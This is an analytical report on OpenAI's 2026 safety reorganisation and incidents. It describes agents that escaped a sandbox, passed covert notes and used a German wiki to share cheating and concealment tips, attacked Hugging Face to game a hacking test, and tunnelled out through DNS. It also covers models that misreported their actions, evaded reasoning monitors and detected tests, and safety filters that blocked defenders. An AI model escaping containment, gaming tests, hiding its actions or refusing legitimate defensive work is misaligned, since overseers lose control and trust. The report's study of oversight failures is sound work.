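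SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. These figures cover every kind of job, not only safety work.

They do provide a rough baseline. Keeping 67% of staff after two years means losing about 18% a year, if people leave at a steady pace. If safety staff left at the same rate as the rest of OpenAI, a group of 200, Zico Kolter's figure for 2026, would lose about 36 people a year. The table has only 15 names over two and a half years. The safety teams were probably smaller in 2024, but the table must still leave out many ordinary departures, and a list of well-known people who left could grow steadily without any unusual cause.

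Kokotajlo's estimate is more useful because it includes the number who stayed. At the baseline rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 with no new members would lose about five people in one year or ten in two. A net fall of 14 would be far above the baseline if it happened within a year, but only somewhat above it over two years, and "once had about 30" does not give a starting date. The estimate also covers only one group in 2024, during the closure of Superalignment, so it is weak evidence about the much larger safety staff of 2026.

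Long careers are rare throughout OpenAI. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring can have this effect even if few people leave, because new recruits lower the average length of service. But with careers there this short, a safety leader who leaves after two or three years is not obviously unusual.

Safety leaders were not the only senior people to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) placed Heidecke's exit within a larger leadership shake-up. Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar also left that summer, and three business executives left or, in Fidji Simo's case, stepped down. That makes four safety departures and three in business, but OpenAI surely has many more senior posts in business, which would make the departure rate higher in safety. With hypothetical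 totals of ten senior safety posts and 30 in business, for example, the rates would be 40% and 10%. The comparison also depends on counting a chief futurist and a head of ethics as safety leaders.

Public resignations over safety also happen at other laboratories. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would exploit what users had told it in confidence. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, later accused them of "gambling with our lives". A change of reporting line at one company would therefore not fix some of the problems that OpenAI's critics have described.

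Lists of departures also omit new hires. Scandinaro and Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Balesni came from Apollo Research, a safety organisation he had helped found, and Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute. All four added experience to OpenAI's safety teams after Leike's public criticism, but they had lost or changed their jobs by the end of 2026.

People who leave are also more likely than other staff to be unhappy, so their opinions may not represent those who stayed. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. The signers do not necessarily agree with Leike or Robinson about OpenAI's culture, but so many signatures make it hard to dismiss concern about speed as the complaint of a few people who had already decided to go.

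Leike in 2024 and Robinson in 2026 both said that safety work lost out to launches. Their shared complaint is better evidence of a problem than the number of people who left, because the two worked on different teams under different managers and gave different details. Leike described a shortage of chips, and Robinson a shortage of time. Neither account proves that the merger made matters worse. OpenAI could make it possible to compare departures from year to year by publishing how many people worked on safety at the start of each year, and how many joined, left or moved to other teams.

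## The Hugging Face attack and the pressure to ship

On 21 July 2026, eleven days after WIRED reported Johannes Heidecke's departure, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI system can exploit software flaws, in a sandbox without direct internet access. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

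An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, played a smaller part. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### From the first signs to the August reports

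Most of these dates come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves the first known stray file in an internal software store |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices this and the notes |
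| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; security staff find signs of a break-in and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | WIRED reports Heidecke's departure |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
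| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role in public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff traced the attack's origins to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The starting date could differ depending on what counts as part of the attack.

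OpenAI had enough information to act well before July. One of its teams had seen the message board in late May, and responders had linked the 27 June alert to "an improvised message board". By the company's account, the leaders who handled the security incident it opened on 5 July, after the crash, did not know about the board, although incident response staff had known about it for eight days.

The advice on 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time. The alert concerned a model probing a network during a test of its hacking skills, which an on-call engineer could easily have taken as a sign that the test was working as planned. It's harder to see why the tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff had found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents found others within a day or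 so.

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that month it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only because they had also been attacking its systems, which set off the alert of 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

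### Why the agents attacked

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

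Much of the trouble began with faulty tasks in the ExploitGym test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible because the flaw the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work far longer than its public products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way around the problem.

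OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI later confirmed that its version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

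Training had made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or exploiting their surroundings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes this as the most uncomfortable finding in the report. The agents that set up the second message board had also been trained while the first one existed. A problem left unaddressed during training in May therefore came back in a test in July.

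Outside experts disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said they had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because their behaviour was so far outside what the company intended. Both descriptions are compatible with METR's findings. The agents kept to the goal of passing the test, but many recognised that attacking another company was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

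### Safeguards that did not cover internal tests

OpenAI had deliberately removed the filters that normally block dangerous requests and reduced the model's tendency to refuse, because a test of hacking ability has to let the model hack. Scientific American quoted Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calling this sort of testing "totally normal".

That reason applies less to monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not change a model's score. OpenAI already used software to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It explained in the technical report that it had focused more on staff's use of coding agents than on research work. The gap therefore seems to have come more from OpenAI's priorities than from the test's requirements.

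OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about this attack, and a known incident is easier to find than a new one. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

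OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would have cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. Those seven might have achieved little without the others' help, but OpenAI would still have needed a sandbox they couldn't escape.

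Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then switched to an openly available Chinese model.

### Who was responsible

OpenAI has not said which manager was responsible for monitoring the tests, or which team saw the message board in May. Its reform plans suggest that responsibility was unclear. The company promised to "clarify decision rights", including who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, and to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves.

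The staff involved included those who chose and ran the tests, those who maintained the research computers and sandboxes, and the security team, which answered the alerts. Tests of dangerous abilities were close to Heidecke's work, so his staff may have been involved, but no published account attributes the June and July decisions to him or his managers.

Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests. It was still making these changes when models escaped a second time, in September.

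### Did the models cross OpenAI's red line?

Several AI safety experts thought the attack met the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber ability, the level at which OpenAI is supposed to halt development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading.

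The agents' independence strongly supports this. They chose their own targets, worked for days and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems, all without human direction. The evidence of breadth is weaker. As Johnston acknowledged, the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. One part of the definition also requires "many" well-defended systems, and one company's servers do not meet that requirement, though another part covers new kinds of attack on a well-defended target.

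OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 25 July, the day her article appeared, it stopped all training and use of the internal model, as a Critical rating would have required. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally gave the model that rating. The Critical rating it announced on 1 September was for Astra, a different model.

The experts also returned to an older dispute about internal safeguards. In February 2026, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping the Framework's protections against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. Johnston pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face attack clearly could. OpenAI might still argue that a test is not the "large-scale use" that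 the rule covers, but that would be hard to argue about a test with tens of thousands of agents.

### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but kept the scope of their investigation narrow. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned reforms.

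The METR report is therefore good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not about why OpenAI failed to stop them. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of that failure. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days, then invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly to read records too long for three people to get through.

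METR also acknowledged that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR depend on the companies for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

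No American law required OpenAI to accept an investigation, and the company still decides whether outsiders have this access. After OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, Tomek Korbak, and two colleagues in October, the three wrote that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access, Forlini reported.

### The German wiki

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over another website as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, identified it as DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site about programming that anyone could edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour, and carried on after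 the site's moderators started deleting pages in June.

OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The denial, as Nolan reports it, does not address the allegation about executives.

Circumstantial evidence also suggests that OpenAI knew. The Nightingale researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and they inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode after the Reuters report but did not say when it had found out. It argued that the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

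The company had a point about the missing standard, and editing an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company. But OpenAI's earlier statements gave readers little hint of the wiki episode. On 28 July it wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, which could be true even if it already knew about the wiki. It also wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had helped exploit Hugging Face. That wording left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped but was already on sale.

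Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but did not confirm when.

### Employees' accounts of commercial pressure

In August, current and former OpenAI employees told WIRED that competitive pressure had crowded out safety work. WIRED did not name them, which makes their accounts hard to weigh. Readers can't tell whether any of them worked on the cyber tests or when the former employees left. But staff who speak without permission risk their jobs, so anonymity alone is a poor reason to disbelieve them.

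The New York Times published more specific evidence on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives saying that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

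These two employees are also unnamed, but the newspaper's reporters saw messages describing their concerns. The warning was about the right problem, since OpenAI later admitted that its monitors had not covered the tests. The opening does not identify the executives, so it is unclear whether they worked in research, safety or elsewhere in the company.

Release dates can explain only part of what happened. The model behind most of the attack had no launch date because OpenAI never meant to sell it, so stopping its test in June would have delayed research but no product. But GPT-5.6 was close to release, and OpenAI launched it two days after the cyber tests resumed. No one has shown that the tests resumed because of the launch.

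OpenAI did not list commercial pressure among the causes in its August summary. It did say that since the attack it had paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". These steps are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down after a public disaster, but they show little about what it was willing to delay in May and June, when acting on the two employees' warnings would have been less disruptive.

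### The attack and the merger

The July merger did not cause these failures. Agents were leaving messages for each other in May, and on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, before Mark Chen announced the new structure. The restart on 7 July fell in or near the week of his memo, too early for a new reporting line to have made much difference.

The attack cannot explain Heidecke's exit either. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, he had already told staff he was leaving, and OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until 20 July. He could have known about the 4 July crash, but nobody has reported a link between it and his decision.

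Some of the failures support Chen's argument for integration. The people running the July tests needed to know that agents had learned to communicate during training, and the people training the models needed to know that cheating was earning rewards. Monitoring every test also takes a lot of computing power, which is easier to get from inside the research team.

The ignored emails support the case for independent safety staff. Two employees had identified the gap in monitoring and told people who could close it, so better communication would not have been enough. They needed someone with the authority to delay the tests despite the schedule. Moving safety staff under a research executive does not give anyone that authority, and may make it harder for anyone to get it.

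OpenAI's silence about the wiki probably continued under the new structure, since the employees who spoke to Reuters in September had known about it for weeks. But lawyers and other executives, rather than Mia Glaese, may have decided what to tell the public.

The merger may not have included the part of the organisation where information got stuck. It put safety and research under one manager, but the alerts of June and July went to the security team, and no published account of the reorganisation places that team under Glaese.

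## Training and release decisions under the new leadership, August to December 2026

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about three weeks after news of the merger. OpenAI denied this. The team was responsible for judging when a model was becoming too dangerous, and OpenAI faced several such decisions over the next four months. These decisions are the first evidence of whether safety staff could still slow the company.

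### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the preparedness team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dent (2026) summarised the report for Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The Next Web linked the change to OpenAI's expected stock market listing. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

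On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web placed the denial above its article and left the article unchanged, but acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts agree on most of the practical arrangement. Each major risk has its own senior specialist, and OpenAI says these specialists report to Saachi Jain. The two accounts disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. If they all report directly to Jain, nobody below her is responsible for preparedness as a whole. The newspaper's sources may have meant this when they described the team as disbanded, while OpenAI may have meant that the same people were still doing the same work.

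The name "Preparedness" was still in at least one OpenAI job title in late September, when Micah Carroll was "RSI Preparedness Lead", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The title does not settle the dispute, because a job title can outlast a team.

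The Next Web objected that no single team now had the whole picture. This could matter for dangers that cross categories. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and at planning laboratory work, but below the danger threshold in both. Someone who used it to break into a supplier's ordering system and then plan an experiment would benefit from both abilities, but neither specialist's tests would necessarily measure the combination. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still notice the combined risk, but only if someone asked about it.

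Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web called this a narrower and probably harder job. The move was not necessarily a demotion, because self-improvement is one of the three risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks, and OpenAI was taking it more seriously. In a policy statement, OpenAI cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that the rise of machine intelligence, including possible self-improvement, called for "extreme caution". It is unclear how Scandinaro's work relates to Carroll's.

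His move may have left a gap in OpenAI's rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, and nobody has publicly held that title since.

### The August slowdown

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped using the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also paused AI training for two weeks from late July to improve its security, Kahn reported. In early August, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web.

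This model was probably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI formally rated Critical for cyber on 1 September. The company published Astra's system card two days later and launched the model that month, so the August slowdown could have delayed the launch by about a month at most.

The disruption to research was probably greater. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. It was also tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. The run was still on hold on 26 August.

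OpenAI disclosed the slowdown itself but has not said who ordered it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate should have made that decision. The Next Web pointed out that "something inside OpenAI still stopped a model going out of the door", although the team most associated with such decisions had reportedly gone in July.

The slowdown is good evidence that a test result could still change OpenAI's plans, but weaker evidence that it could delay a model for long. The 2025 Framework had not defined the safeguards for a Critical model, so in August OpenAI had to write the requirement and judge whether Astra met it while a launch was pending.

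### The September escape and the second pause

On Sunday 20 September an agent escaped from a sandbox again. OpenAI was testing it, without internet access, on a task that involved searching for information. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

Engineers can easily overlook this route because much ordinary software needs DNS to work. In a common version, a program hides a message in a name it sends to the resolver for lookup. The resolver passes the name to an outside server, which hides an answer in its reply. Blocking web traffic doesn't help, because no web page is opened.

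OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", Kahn reported. The escape seems to have done little harm, but an agent could use a similar gap to send out private data. This was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its security improvements on 18 August.

OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. Carroll wrote on X that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had secured its systems further. Inference means running a model, so staff also could not test these models or use them for research. OpenAI said that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again itself.

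Someone whose title included preparedness announced the pause, which suggests that the safety staff were at least closely involved, but it is unclear whether Carroll or Jain ordered it. It is also unclear how long the pause lasted.

The pause did not stop product launches. OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within about a week of the escape, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). These releases were consistent with the pause, because Carroll's statement covered only the most capable models. The pause therefore reduced OpenAI's research time more than its sales.

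OpenAI published a technical report on the escape on Friday 25 September, five days after it happened. It had taken much longer to disclose the German wiki. Earlier that week Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The published escape may therefore not have been the only one that weekend. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions about Transluce's evidence.

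The Next Web proposed in August that the real test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI passed that test in September by announcing the pause itself. Its disclosure of incidents is harder to judge while Transluce's finding remains unexplained.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it described as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A tool like this can help staff stop a workload faster once that decision is made, but they still need permission to use it.

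### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the report on the escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

Jain said OpenAI scrapped the launch because the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One evaluation tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

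These two faults are worse in combination. If an agent deletes files without permission, the user can restore them from a backup, but if the agent doesn't report the deletion, the user may not notice until the backup is gone too. The risk also grows with longer tasks, and OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at working without human help.

Press accounts made the failure sound more dramatic than OpenAI did. According to Gangwar's headline, the model lied, cheated and opened apps without permission, while OpenAI's phrase suggests that it only narrowly missed the standard. Both could be accurate, because a model might do all of these things rarely and still fall just short of a strict standard. The scores would help settle the question, but the only public comparison was that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra.

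In September OpenAI cancelled the flagship launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to go beyond what users wanted. The company had launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July despite a similar tendency, so either its standard had become stricter or Astra's results were considerably worse.

The decision hurt OpenAI, but less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company still had a new flagship to sell. OpenAI also went ahead with other 6.1 models, publishing a safety addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and listing GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models by November.

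It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, which suggests that her staff's tests were the reason, but she has no veto under the Framework. The Wall Street Journal also had the story, so OpenAI may have been confirming a leak rather than choosing to announce the cancellation.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

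For example, a user might ask an agent to update three spreadsheets, one of which no longer exists. The agent updates two and reports that it has finished, without mentioning the missing one. OpenAI dealt with this partly by adding instructions to Codex, which reduced the omissions substantially. Adding instructions is much quicker than retraining the model, but it doesn't help people who use the model through other software.

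The omissions resemble one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, since both concern what a model tells the user about its work. Failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, and GPT-6.2 Astra had improved at avoiding improper actions. These differences could justify launching GPT-6.2 Astra after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark that outsiders could use to check the decision.

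Other results make the good scores less reassuring. The system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. When a model can detect tests, its scores are less reliable and OpenAI has more need of those monitors.

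*How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated raises a question about the company's fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and has testers search for misbehaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached users about a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the September cancellation delayed OpenAI's next release by roughly that long, although GPT-6.2 Astra was presumably a better product.

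### Who could have made these decisions

OpenAI has not named the person who made any of these decisions. The people in charge of safety were mostly the same as in July.

| Post | Holder | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | No reported change in her role since July |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | Interim in July; OpenAI called her "our head of safety" in August |
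| Head of preparedness | No known holder | Dylan Scandinaro had moved by mid-August |
| RSI preparedness lead | Micah Carroll | Had this title in late September |
| Leaders for cyber, and for biological and chemical risks | Not named | Report to Jain |

It is unclear whether Jain's post became permanent, because OpenAI has announced neither an end to her interim status nor another appointment. By late September she was explaining a cancelled launch to the press as the company's safety chief, so she was doing the full job whatever her formal status. An interim head who hoped to keep the post might find it harder to oppose her manager, but the launch was still cancelled.

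The clearest evidence of internal authority would be a costly decision to stop over a problem that no outsider knew about. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests of a model that the public could not use. The company could probably have launched it with a warning, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside pressure can explain much more of the late-July training pause. By then the Hugging Face attack was public, and members of Congress were asking questions. The August slowdown is a mixed case, because OpenAI's own tests identified the critical cyber abilities, but the company had just admitted to a cyberattack and would have found them very hard to ignore.

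The September pause is also mixed evidence. OpenAI might once have fixed such a minor escape without stopping anything, which suggests that internal standards had changed. But the company was under close scrutiny, and Transluce was publishing evidence about the same weekend, so outside pressure may also explain the pause.

The attack may also have given safety staff more influence. In the spring, executives had reportedly told two worried employees that tests had to go ahead quickly. Anyone who heard the same warning in September would have seen what happened when nobody acted on it. Safety staff could lose influence gained this way as the attack fades from memory.

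It isn't known whether safety staff and research managers disagreed about any of these decisions, so none of them shows safety staff winning an argument. Pachocki, a research leader, was himself calling for caution. Defenders of the merger could say that this is how integration should work, with both sides looking at the same evidence and agreeing. But outsiders would see the same thing if safety staff had objected to a different launch and lost, because OpenAI's pauses and cancellations became public, while a failed objection to the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, if anyone made one, probably would not.

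### Why OpenAI let outside assessors in

OpenAI's other major change that autumn, a promise of access for independent evaluators, came mostly from outside pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let such evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research described these commitments as part of a wider call by AI companies' leaders to control the pace of development.

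Since GPT-4, OpenAI had given some outside testers early versions of its models before launch, and their tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception, long independent tasks and cyberattacks. But outside tests often came late, when a model was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Late tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its internal work or how staff respond to an alert.

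On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gave the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept such delays because publishing a flaw that still exists helps attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding about a model's honesty, because users may need the finding before they rely on the model.

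*OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments**, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The table shows what each agreed to examine.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
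| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought all four were good choices but that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a group that reports mainly to the company's researchers is not much of a check on them.

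After their dismissal in October, Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues said they feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR. OpenAI instead gave METR a new and potentially broader assignment, including checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) and records from OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors. They also agreed in principle on a separate test of those monitors.

### Access, disputes and publication

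Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read many records of earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

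If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if necessary. This gives the committee a group that runs its own tests and can bring it the results without going through Jain or Glaese. The committee previously seemed to lack such a group.

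The committee will also receive the full report. The public version will be narrower, because OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap because an internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour under these terms, it could tell the committee but not the public.

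Apollo's rules allow its assessors to talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also has difficulty publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that tends not to appear in records.

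Apollo has more protection over its written findings. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits on its work as essential to the project.

None of this matches an employee's access, and Transluce wrote that its own was "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show whether staff had raised a concern that never reached a formal report, as happened before July.

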